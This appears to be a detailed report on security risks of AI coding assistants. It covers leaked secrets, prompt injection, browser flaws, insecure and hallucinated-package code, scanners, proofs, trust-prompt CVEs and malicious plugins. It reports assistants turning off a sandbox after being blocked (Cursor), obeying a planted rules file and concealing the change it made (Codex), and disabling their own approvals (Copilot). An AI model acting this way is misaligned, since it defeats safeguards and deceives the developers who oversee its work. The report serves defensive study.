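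Entropy is a rough guide because it ignores the order of the characters. The string "abcdefgh" scores 3, higher than "password". A threshold high enough to skip ordinary words will also skip weak passwords that people make up, but it will still flag many harmless strings, such as the long identifiers that version-control software gives to commits.

Scanners therefore also consider context, such as whether the string follows a label like "password". GitGuardian then uses a machine-learning filter to remove false alarms. Its internal tests suggest that about 99% of the remaining alarms are real, though the company accepts that the filter discards some ambiguous cases.

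A scanner can also **check whether a key still works** by trying it with the service that issued it. This helps a team decide what to fix first, but GitGuardian estimates that a team that fixed only the secrets confirmed as working would leave 46% of critical secrets unaddressed, because many cannot be tested automatically. A key removed from the code remains in the repository's history, so the owner also has to cancel it at the service, and many never do. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026.

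A push uploads a developer's commits to a shared server such as GitHub. If a scanner runs only after the push, strangers may already have copied any secret it finds. **Push blocking** scans the upload and refuses it if it contains a recognised secret, so the developer can remove the secret before it reaches the server. GitGuardian thinks GitHub's version, Push Protection, helps explain why the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable. Keys from newer services are more likely to get through.

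Even a perfect push block would not cover the first route, because the model provider already has any key the assistant read before copying it into the code. A similar filter can run on prompts. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* recommends removing strings that match known key formats from requests before sending them, but notes that this won't catch sensitive data that doesn't look like a key.

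### When the user passes on the attacker's request

An assistant can leak a secret without changing any code, so a code scan has nothing to inspect. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, for example, Claude sent out a deceived employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often deceptions succeed in general.

A test of user intent would not have stopped it either, because the pasted request asked for exactly these actions. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. A reviewer could have spotted the problem only by knowing that the employee didn't understand what they had pasted. Keeping the credentials outside the assistant's sandbox works even if nobody knows that.

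The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. Staff shared it in the company's internal Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's AI agents read Slack, so text that had fooled a person could now act as a prompt injection. The team added a marker to the discussion to notice if an agent picked it up.

### Browsers built into assistants

Many assistants now include a browser for previewing web applications or reading documentation. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published flaws in the built-in browsers of five products under the name EMBRACE. In *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that the publication also advertises the firm's monitoring product, but considers the technical details well documented.

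An ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. A web page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser controls the address bar. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), the vendors of these coding tools had loosened the restrictions in their built-in browsers so that the assistant could preview projects and read pages, and one of the three rules failed in each product.

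| Product | Consequence of the flaw | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A page in a project could read files anywhere on the disk | No fix |
| Visual Studio Code | Same as Codex | No fix |
| Claude Desktop | Same as Codex | Fixed |
| Cursor | A web page could get an attacker's program to run | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A fake sign-in page could display GitHub's real address | Fixed on 13 October |

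The file-reading flaw is the most direct threat to secrets. When a developer asks the assistant to set up a malicious project and clicks the assistant's link to a page inside it, the page reads files far outside the project. On Forever's own machine, the page collected login keys, project settings files and npm tokens and sent them out, with no visible sign. Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop had a check meant to confine such pages to the project folder, but it was incomplete. Codex had no such check.

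After the click, the page itself reads the secrets and sends them. The model doesn't request an action that a reviewer could refuse, and the secrets never enter a commit that a scanner could inspect.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the attack works only after the developer has declared a project trusted. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that everyone accepts the trust prompt because an assistant is unusable otherwise. Anthropic accepted a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes a flaw that Noma found in the desktop version of Claude Code and that also let a malicious page steal keys. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10 and released a more complete fix after Noma found a way around the first one.

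The Cursor attack did involve the model. A web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, the assistant asked to run it, and the developer approved it with one key press. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the assistant turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time. Forever's test command only opened a calculator, but a real attacker could have started any program with the developer's full privileges.

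## Insecure and malicious code suggestions, and scanning them before release

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a web page that shows a customer's order. The assistant writes a function that takes the order number from the visitor's request, looks up the order in a database and displays it. The page works and its tests pass, but the function has two security holes. It puts the visitor's text directly into the database query, which allows SQL injection, so a visitor could read or change other data. It also never checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, so any customer can read every other customer's orders.

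Those holes were unintentional, but in other cases an attacker steers the assistant towards bad code by planting material that the model reads or learns from. Models also sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install the package. A scan of the order page's code would not detect a dangerous package name, so a team needs more than one kind of check.

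### How often working code is insecure

The best-known early figure comes from a 2021 study, which found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-sensitive code were vulnerable. That figure is now out of date, because Copilot then only completed snippets and newer models have replaced the one it used.

Veracode, which sells code scanning, runs the most widely quoted current test. The test gives models 80 coding tasks that can each be solved securely or insecurely. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that more than 100 models wrote insecure code 45% of the time. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 newer models. GPT-5.5 did best, with secure code on 68% of tasks, while six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%.

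Veracode reports that security has stalled at a 56% pass rate, which it describes as an average over more than 100 models tested across four years. Adding 11 new models could hardly have moved that average. The new models' own scores are more informative, and most are no better than the old average. Veracode also chose its test tasks because they involve a security decision. Much ordinary code involves none, so the results don't mean that 44% of AI-written code is vulnerable.

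Two academic benchmarks test complete assistants instead of models alone. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws its 105 tasks from the history of 41 C and C++ projects. In each task, the assistant receives the project as it stood just before a human developer introduced a memory flaw, a bug that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and has to build the same feature the developer was building. The best combination, an open-source harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code on 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure on 23.8%, so about half of its working solutions were secure.

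This comparison doesn't show whether assistants or people write safer code. Chen and colleagues chose only tasks that a person had got wrong, so the human score is necessarily zero.

The newer benchmark, from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), is harder and covers more kinds of flaw. It uses 150 known vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each one, the researchers removed the code around the flaw and asked an assistant to rewrite it at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project, which made 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether an attack on the running program succeeded.

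Five of the six models produced working code on about 90% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of code that both worked and was secure, at 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Some of the team work for Alibaba's Qwen group. The group's model helped write the tests and was also one of the six tested, but it ranked in the middle.

| Test | What the percentage is a share of | Best result |
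|---|---|---|
| Veracode, 2026 | 80 tasks with a secure and an insecure solution | 68% secure |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 105 changes in which a person had introduced a memory flaw | 23.8% working and secure |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 450 tasks built around 150 known vulnerabilities, most of them chosen for difficulty | 25.1% working and secure |

Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many files, so their 25% figure is not an estimate for everyday code. Their results do show that passing tests is poor evidence of security. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked on 89.1% of tasks, but only about 28% of that working code was secure.

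The results by type of flaw are more useful to a developer than the totals. In Veracode's test, models avoided SQL injection 83% of the time but avoided cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as a program in someone else's browser, only 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that assistants did best on memory flaws, where 34.3% of attempts produced code that worked and was secure. The share was 18.3% for access control, which includes the order page's missing permission check. Only one attempt in 144 succeeded when the code had to withhold private data that nobody had described as private.

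Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the source of each defence. A careful programmer checks the length of a piece of data as part of writing good code. But the rule for who may see an order is a policy, and the assistant can't infer it from the code if nobody wrote it down.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

Benchmarks measure what assistants do on chosen tasks, while Georgia Tech's SSLab looks for harm in released software by tracing published vulnerabilities back to the code that caused them. The lab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes software that starts from the change that fixed a vulnerability, uses the project's history to find the earlier change that introduced it, and checks that earlier change for traces of an AI tool. A language model then judges whether the AI-written code caused the vulnerability.

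Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 such vulnerabilities between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical. The lab had scanned 46,831 security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities). The resulting share of 0.17% means very little, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix and the method can't trace a vulnerability without one. The method also misses AI-written code if the developer removes the tool's label.

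Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count, then 74, was a lower bound and should not be read as a ratio. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely AI-written. The lab could confirm only about 20 of those cases.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives 6 cases for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. GitGuardian's counts showed that labelled Claude Code commits multiplied during 2025. With so much more labelled code, traced flaws would rise even if each line were as safe as before, so the increase doesn't show that the code became riskier.

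### Suggestions that an attacker has steered

An attacker can influence the code an assistant writes through the material it reads during a task. As in the prompt injection tests described earlier, text planted in a rules file can make the assistant put a harmful command into the project's code, where it looks like the assistant's own work.

The other route is the model's training data. AI companies train models on large amounts of public code, so an attacker could publish many examples that share a chosen flaw and hope that a future model learns to repeat it. The flaw would then reach developers who never opened anything the attacker wrote. But the attack is slow and hard to target, because the attacker has to wait for a new model and can't know which examples its maker will keep.

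Models repeat flawed code from their training data. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. The projects' programmers had introduced those flaws by accident, so the finding makes deliberate poisoning of training data plausible but isn't evidence that anyone has done it successfully.

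A scanner reports a flaw, such as a database query built from a visitor's text, in the same way whether the model made a mistake or an attacker planned it. But an attacker can choose a flaw that scanners rarely find, such as a missing permission check, and can test it against popular scanners first. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence that code is safe when someone may have planted a flaw than when the only concern is mistakes.

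### Packages that don't exist

Programmers usually install packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Slopsquatting is publishing a malicious package under a name that a model has invented. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

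In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 invented package names. He gave each model about 40,000 programming questions and looked up the package names from the answers in the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to a package that didn't exist when the model wrote the answer. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

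An earlier study asked 2024's models the same questions and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, was level with the commercial models at 4.8%. So the worst rates have disappeared among leading models, but the best rate has not improved since 2024.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names. These names are the most useful to an attacker because registering one could affect users of all five models, although the registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of them. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character.

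Attackers have made little use of invented package names. Of the 2,282 that Churilov found, 25 were registered as real packages within about six months. At least one of these contained malware, but he did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and defenders also register names to keep attackers away. His list of shared names had been public by mistake during those six months, so he could compare registration rates. People registered 1.0% of the published names and 1.1% of the rest, but the groups were so small that only a large effect of publication would have been detectable. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

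Package names can be hard to check because, in Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. For instance, the image library Pillow loads as "PIL". Churilov's earlier versions counted many such names as invented, and correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

The tests used models answering questions without tools. An assistant that tries to install an invented package gets an error and can look for the right one, so the mistake is harmless. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the assistant gets no warning. Checking only that a package exists therefore doesn't catch this attack.

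*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a more careful check. Its software extracts each package name from the model's code and matches the name used to load the package to the one used to install it. It then flags suspicious names using the registry's information about each package. When a name is flagged, the software prompts the model to try again and, after several failures, passes the task to another model. A stricter company can let developers install only from an approved list, though this causes some delay whenever someone needs a new package.

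### How the scans work

**Static analysis** examines code without running it. Simple tools look for risky patterns in the text. More thorough ones follow data through the program, and on the order page such a tool would work roughly like this:

1. It breaks the code down into functions, variables and calls.
2. It marks the places where outsiders' data enters. Here that is the order number in the visitor's request.
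3. It follows the order number through each variable and function that handles it.
4. It finds that the number becomes part of a command and that the program sends this command to the database, with no step in between that makes the text safe.
5. It reports the whole path, with the line numbers.

The line at fault and its repair look like this:

```
db.run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + order_id)      # flagged
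db.run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", order_id)      # safe
```

The second version sets the command's structure before adding the order number. This is the standard remedy for SQL injection, so the scanner stops reporting the line.

The page still shows any order to any customer. The scanner usually misses this because the page is meant to look up orders, so the data never reaches an operation the scanner considers dangerous. The flaw is a missing permission check, and nothing in the code records that orders are private. A team can write its own rule, for example that every function that loads an order must first call the permission check, but somebody has to think of the rule and keep it up to date.

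Static analysis therefore complements current models well for some flaws and poorly for others. Models did worst in Veracode's test on cross-site scripting and log injection. In both, untrusted text flows to a place where it does harm, and a scanner can follow that flow. When the defence depends on an unwritten policy, assistants and scanners both tend to fail.

**Dependency checks** compare the name and version of each package a project uses, including packages required by other packages, with databases of known vulnerabilities and malware. They work well for known problems but poorly for newly uploaded malicious packages. They need to run before installation because some packages run code as they install, and an assistant may install one partway through a task, long before anyone proposes the change for review.

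**Dynamic tests** run the program and watch what it does. Fuzzing feeds it huge numbers of odd or random inputs and looks for crashes. Property-based testing checks whether a stated rule holds for many generated inputs, and a model can propose the rules. Anthropic had an agent do this for more than 100 popular Python packages. The agent found a real bug in the numerical library NumPy, but the fix it suggested was wrong.

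A dynamic test would catch the missing permission check if somebody wrote one in which a customer requests another customer's order. A test that only looks for crashes would miss the flaw, because the page doesn't crash.

| Check | Where it usually runs | The joined query | The missing permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Simple rules in the editor or at each commit, deeper analysis on a proposed change | Usually finds it | Usually misses it |
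| Dependency check | On a proposed change and in the build, ideally also before installation | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Dynamic test | In the build, on a running copy | Finds it if a test sends hostile input | Finds it if a test uses two customers |
| Review by a model | In the editor or on a proposed change | Often finds it | Depends on whether the model can work out the rule |

Developers run quick checks early because they won't wait ten minutes each time they save a file. Secret scanning also belongs at the commit or push, before a key leaves the machine. Slower checks run on a proposed change or in the build, where they can examine the whole project and stop a release.

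### Review by another model

A language model can analyze what code is supposed to do, so it may be able to find flaws like the missing permission check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested this on 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects. In a logic bug, software breaks a rule it should follow. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the faulty code and three attempts at each bug. To count as a discovery, the model had to produce an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently.

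With only the source code, the reviewing model found 11 of the 21 bugs. When the researchers also told it which rule the software should obey, it found 20. Fuzzing with a model's help found none without the rule and one with it. The bugs came from programs that compress data, decode images and store databases, so the results are only a rough guide to how well a model would review permission checks. But they suggest that a team could get much more from a reviewing model by writing down rules such as "customers may see only their own orders".

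Newer models find more bugs, though memory may explain part of the gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug from the source code alone, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Anthropic also asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code, and recent models remembered most of those published before 2025. Of the nine bugs that no model remembered, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one, and Mythos 5.2 found five. Memory therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement, but Mythos 5.2 still missed four of the nine.

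A second model might also catch flaws that the first one missed. In the test by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote working, secure code on 44.0% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. They conclude that using a second model as a reviewer would help. That is likely, but a model that writes a piece of code correctly won't necessarily spot the flaw in another model's version.

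### False alarms, and whether feedback makes the code safer

Chen and colleagues manually checked 120 pieces of AI-written code that Semgrep, a popular static scanner, had flagged. About 11% were vulnerable, 39% were risky under certain conditions, and just under 50% were harmless.

This is the share of alarms that were false. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless code that a scanner flags, and it can be far lower. If 20 of 1,000 functions are flawed, a scanner that catches 15 of them and wrongly flags 15 of the 980 harmless functions has a false alarm rate of only 1.5%, yet half of its alarms are false. When flaws are rare, even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms, and developers who keep seeing them may stop reading the reports.

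Models seem to do better on this measure, but the evidence is weak. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms examined 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so we don't know how many of the other 21,119 are real.

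The model was worse at judging how serious a flaw was. Of 27 published flaws with official vulnerability numbers, it had rated eight as critical, but outside reviewers upheld only one of those ratings. In one case, an attacker would first have needed a privileged internal password, but this could not be determined from the source code. A team that fixed flaws in the order of the model's severity ratings would often start with the wrong ones.

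An assistant could deal with the alarms itself if the harness ran a scanner after each edit and returned the findings to the model, which would then repair the code. Wu and colleagues tested a weaker kind of prompting that gives some idea of what to expect. They repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With the reminder |
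|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, this is a large gain from a one-sentence reminder, and the code worked about as often as before. Those models could evidently avoid many flaws but didn't do so until prompted. A scanner's report is more specific than the reminder because it includes the line and the data's path, so it should help at least as much with flaws the scanner can detect. The reminder hardly helped with withholding private data or refusing forbidden network destinations, and scanner feedback probably wouldn't either, because the scanner doesn't have the policy to check against.

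Feedback also seems to fail sometimes. When Kimi K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes treated the test as too strict and left the code unchanged. An assistant might also make a check pass without removing the flaw. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite the security tests they inherited because many inspected the program's text, so flawed code could sometimes pass if it contained the right comments. Letting the check block the release and testing the repaired program's behaviour is safer than trusting the assistant's report of a fix.

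### Machine-checked proof

All of these checks can miss a flaw. A test tries only some inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover every input of a given kind. Programmers have long known how to prove that software has certain properties, but the work took experts years, so they did it for very few programs.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, used Claude to write them for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had small test programs that feed it random inputs. Claude turned these tests into precise mathematical statements that the program behaves properly on every input, not just those tried, and then proved each statement. When it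 found a bug that made a statement false, it repaired the program and proved the statement for the repaired version.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a separate program called Rocq checks every step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that this suits language models because the checker rejects a nonsensical proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also small, which makes it much easier to trust than the model.

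People still have to read the statements, because the guarantee covers only what is in them. The statements described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover 239 test programs. Given any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee doesn't cover functions in the same libraries that the test programs don't call.

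The proofs also concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops or servers use, running in a mathematical model of Linux. They don't automatically apply to the same library compiled for an ordinary laptop, because that is a different program. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* adds that the proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time and have all their code in a single file.

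The work found bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that random testing would rarely reach.

A proof can also be correct while the software that runs the program has a bug. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had a proof in another proof system, Lean. According to jmason.ie (2026), which quotes the post, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program itself but revealed two bugs outside the part the proofs covered, including a memory error in the Lean software on which the program ran.

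Sometimes the proof is about a simplified description of the program, and the program may not match it. Developers working on the Monad blockchain met this problem, as category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* explains. They first proved their rules for account balances on such a description, which exposed a design error before anyone had written the code. They later had to prove separately that the code did the same thing as the description.

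A proof that the order page never crashes would not stop the page from revealing customers' orders to other people. Someone would first have to state the rule that the page must show each order only to its owner. Claude could then try to prove that the page follows this rule, and a checker could confirm the proof.

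## Checking project settings, plugins and skills before the assistant runs

Code scans examine the software a team plans to release, but a repository can also contain settings for the assistant. Some of these settings can start programs as soon as a developer opens the project. Configuration checks inspect the settings, and any add-ons the developer installs, before the assistant uses them.

### Why settings behave like code

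A coding assistant's settings can contain commands, whereas most programs' settings only choose between options that the makers provided. A hook can run a command at the start of a session, and the entry for a local MCP server includes the command that starts the server. The harness runs these commands itself, so the model's training against prompt injection does not protect against them.

Other settings are dangerous even though they contain no command. One may let the assistant run commands without asking. Another sets which server receives the harness's requests, and Forever Security used such a setting to capture login tokens. A rules file adds standing instructions that the model treats as the developer's own.

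Teams keep these files in the repository because a shared hook can tidy the code after every edit and a shared server list saves each new colleague an hour of setup. But anyone who can get a change to these files accepted into the project can use them to run commands on colleagues' machines, so even a two-line change to a settings file needs as careful a review as a change to the program.

### When the trust question appears

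Suppose a developer clones a stranger's repository and starts an assistant in it. A safe harness works in this order:

1. The clone copies the project to the developer's disk, including any settings for the assistant. Nothing in it has run yet.
2. The developer starts the assistant in the project's folder.
3. The harness asks whether the developer trusts the folder.
4. If the developer agrees, the harness reads the project's settings, runs any start-up hooks, starts the MCP servers, and applies the permissions and standing instructions.
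5. The developer types a request, and the harness sends the model its first prompt.

Claude Code used to do part of step 4 before step 3. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer clones a repository whose settings contain a hook, intending to review a proposed change. Claude Code read those settings at startup, so the hook ran before the trust question appeared.

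The public register of vulnerabilities gives each flaw a CVE number. It includes at least four flaws of this general kind in Claude Code:

| Flaw | What a hostile project could do before the developer agreed | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Run its own code | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Send the user's Anthropic key to an attacker | 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Turn off permission prompts and skip the trust question | 2.1.53 |
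| CVE-2026-40068 | Pass as a folder the developer already trusted, then run its hooks | 2.1.84 |

NIST's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) notes that the attack required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, which people do when they look at a stranger's project. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* describes a leak in which Claude Code read the project's setting for where to send requests and began sending them before asking whether the user trusted the project.

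Published severity scores for these two flaws differ. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the American standards institute NIST, displays its own scores alongside those of outside organisations. The scores also use two versions of the same ten-point scale. The difference is trivial for CVE-2025-59536, for which CIRCL's *fkie_cve-2025-59536* (2025), a copy of the database's record, lists 8.8 from the database and 8.7 from GitHub.

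The two scores for the leak fall in different severity categories. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives the database's score as 7.5 (high), while GitHub's is 5.3 (medium). The harm from the leak depends on what the stolen key can be used for, and GitHub assumed it would be limited. The database's scores, 8.8 and 7.5, are the best ones for comparing the two flaws because they come from one organisation and use one version of the scale.

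Anthropic fixed all three flaws reported to it by making Claude Code wait for the developer's agreement before it reads or runs the project's settings. Anthropic advises other companies to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk.

That rule has been hard to follow completely. According to ClawdBytes (2026), a repost of a news report and so a weak source, CVE-2026-33068 arose because Claude Code used the project's settings to determine its permission mode before asking about trust. NIST's *CVE-2026-40068* describes a subtler flaw in how Claude Code recognised folders the developer had already trusted. It relied on a file inside the repository without checking that file's contents, so an attacker who knew or guessed the location of a trusted folder could make a hostile project pass as that folder. This flaw first appeared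 in version 2.1.63, after Anthropic had fixed the other three. The code that decides whether to show the trust prompt must therefore also avoid relying on the project's own files.

Other assistants have had similar flaws. Liu and colleagues list cases in Codex (CVE-2025-61260), Cursor (CVE-2025-54135 and CVE-2025-59944) and the editor Zed (CVE-2025-55012). They note that such attacks often take effect before the developer sees any warning.

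The flaw that let Copilot turn off its own approvals took effect later, while the assistant was running. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that the assistant did this by editing the project's settings file. The database scores this flaw at 7.8 and lists it as CVE-2025-53773, though Liu and colleagues give a different number. The settings could be harmless when the developer opened the project, so a check then would have found nothing. Either the check has to run again whenever the settings change, or the harness has to prevent the assistant from editing them.

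Even in the right place, the trust question offers limited protection. One answer covers every hook, server and permission in the project, and developers nearly always agree. If the harness saves the answer, a later update to the project can add a hook the developer has never seen. The question would be more useful if the harness listed the commands it was about to run. Until then, a developer can read the settings files in a plain text editor before starting the assistant.

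### Skills and plugins from public marketplaces

Developers also choose to install add-ons, often from marketplaces where almost anyone can publish. Snyk (2026), a company that sells security scanners, reported that publishing a skill on the marketplace ClawHub took only a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old. ClawHub did not review skills for security or require publishers to sign them.

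Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in February 2026 and found at least one critical issue in 534 of them (13.4%). Its critical category covers signs of prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. In total, 1,467 skills (36.8%) had at least one flaw of any severity, such as a key written into the skill. Human reviewers confirmed that 76 of the scanned skills (1.9%) were malicious, and eight of those were still available when Snyk published its results.

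Snyk's headline exaggerates these results. It describes the 1,467 as malicious payloads and puts prompt injection at 36%, but most of the 1,467 had flaws that nobody had shown to be malicious, and the prompt injection detector flagged only 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. The figure of 76 is better supported. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, the same 1.9% rate as Snyk's 76. Both audits relied heavily on one marketplace, so rates on other marketplaces may differ.

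Snyk also reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no alarms on 100 popular skills from another marketplace. Both results are weak evidence of how the scanner performs on unfamiliar skills. The malicious examples seem to have come from Snyk's own scan, so the test would leave out any skills the scanner missed. Popular skills are also less likely to look suspicious. Across ClawHub, the detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of skills, more than five times the share confirmed as malicious, so either many malicious skills remain unconfirmed or many of those alarms were false.

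Scanners that look only for harmful code can miss a malicious skill because the harmful part may be plain English. OX Security, another vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Among the skills it flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or similar manipulation, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. Running code at installation is a common warning sign in ordinary packages, but none of the flagged skills did this.

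A harmful add-on can do a lot of damage because it usually has all the developer's privileges. In guidance on Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) warns that nothing in a plugin runs in a sandbox. It adds that components can call one another, so a skill may invoke a command that runs a script that contacts an MCP server. A developer who reads only the skill's description has reviewed very little of what the skill can set off.

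### A software package that writes a rules file

A harmful rules file can also appear after the developer has checked the project. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security team tested this on Codex. The team wrote a malicious software package and made a small program depend on it. When Codex built the program, the package detected that it was running inside Codex and created a rules file.

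The developer asked Codex to change the program's greeting. Codex followed the new rules file instead, adding a five-minute delay to the program and leaving it out of its description of the change. It also asked other AI tools, in a comment, not to mention the delay in their summaries.

OpenAI replied that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of any compromised package. That is largely right, since the package could run code in the same environment and edit the program directly. The rules file mainly makes the change easier to hide, because the delay comes with work the developer requested and the description of that work doesn't mention it. Someone who relies on the description would probably miss the delay, though they would notice it if they read every changed line.

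NVIDIA recommends that developers use exact, known versions of packages and monitor AGENTS.md for unexpected changes. The planted file had not been committed to the project, so a harness that loaded only committed rules files would have ignored it. That restriction would inconvenience developers who keep personal, uncommitted rules in a project.

### Plugin4Shell

A marketplace can stop a plugin from changing after review by pinning it, which means recording the exact version that reviewers approved and installing only that one. The record is usually a commit hash, a 40-character string that the version-control software Git computes from a version's contents and history. Any change to the files produces a different hash, so the plugin's author should not be able to replace the approved version unnoticed.

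On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that this protection had failed in four major assistants. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the assistant would still report that it had installed the approved version.

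Users didn't have to do anything for the attack to reach them. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace next moved the pin to a new version, the replacement could reach people who had installed the plugin long before.

The attacker needs control of a plugin's repository. They could publish a useful plugin and change it once it became popular, or take over someone else's. In earlier research, AIR counted 925 skills affected by such takeovers, used by 134,000 agents. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and filter, and claims in its disclosure that customers who used them were safe. But it had working attacks against all four products, and two of the vendors fixed the flaw, which is good evidence that the problem was real.

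Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 fixed the flaw. By 21 September, Microsoft had not released a patch for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. GitHub responded that its platform blocks the misleading names the attack relies on, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. The block also doesn't protect Gemini CLI, which had a different version of the flaw.

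*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the repair needs only one more line of code in the assistant, to identify the downloaded version and stop if it doesn't match the pin. The check has to be in the assistant because the download happens on the developer's machine, where the marketplace can't see the result.

Rashidi describes CVE-2025-59536 as a gap between a check and the action that depends on it. Plugin4Shell has a similar gap, because the assistant could run a different version of the plugin from the one reviewers approved. There is little research on this part of the problem. Of the 39 papers Rashidi classified on the security of agents' actions, only one was mainly about how people package skills and plugins.

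### What each check proves

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which assistants, add-ons and servers people use | Whether any of them is safe |
| Approved list | Someone responsible accepted this plugin or server | Whether it still behaves as it did then |
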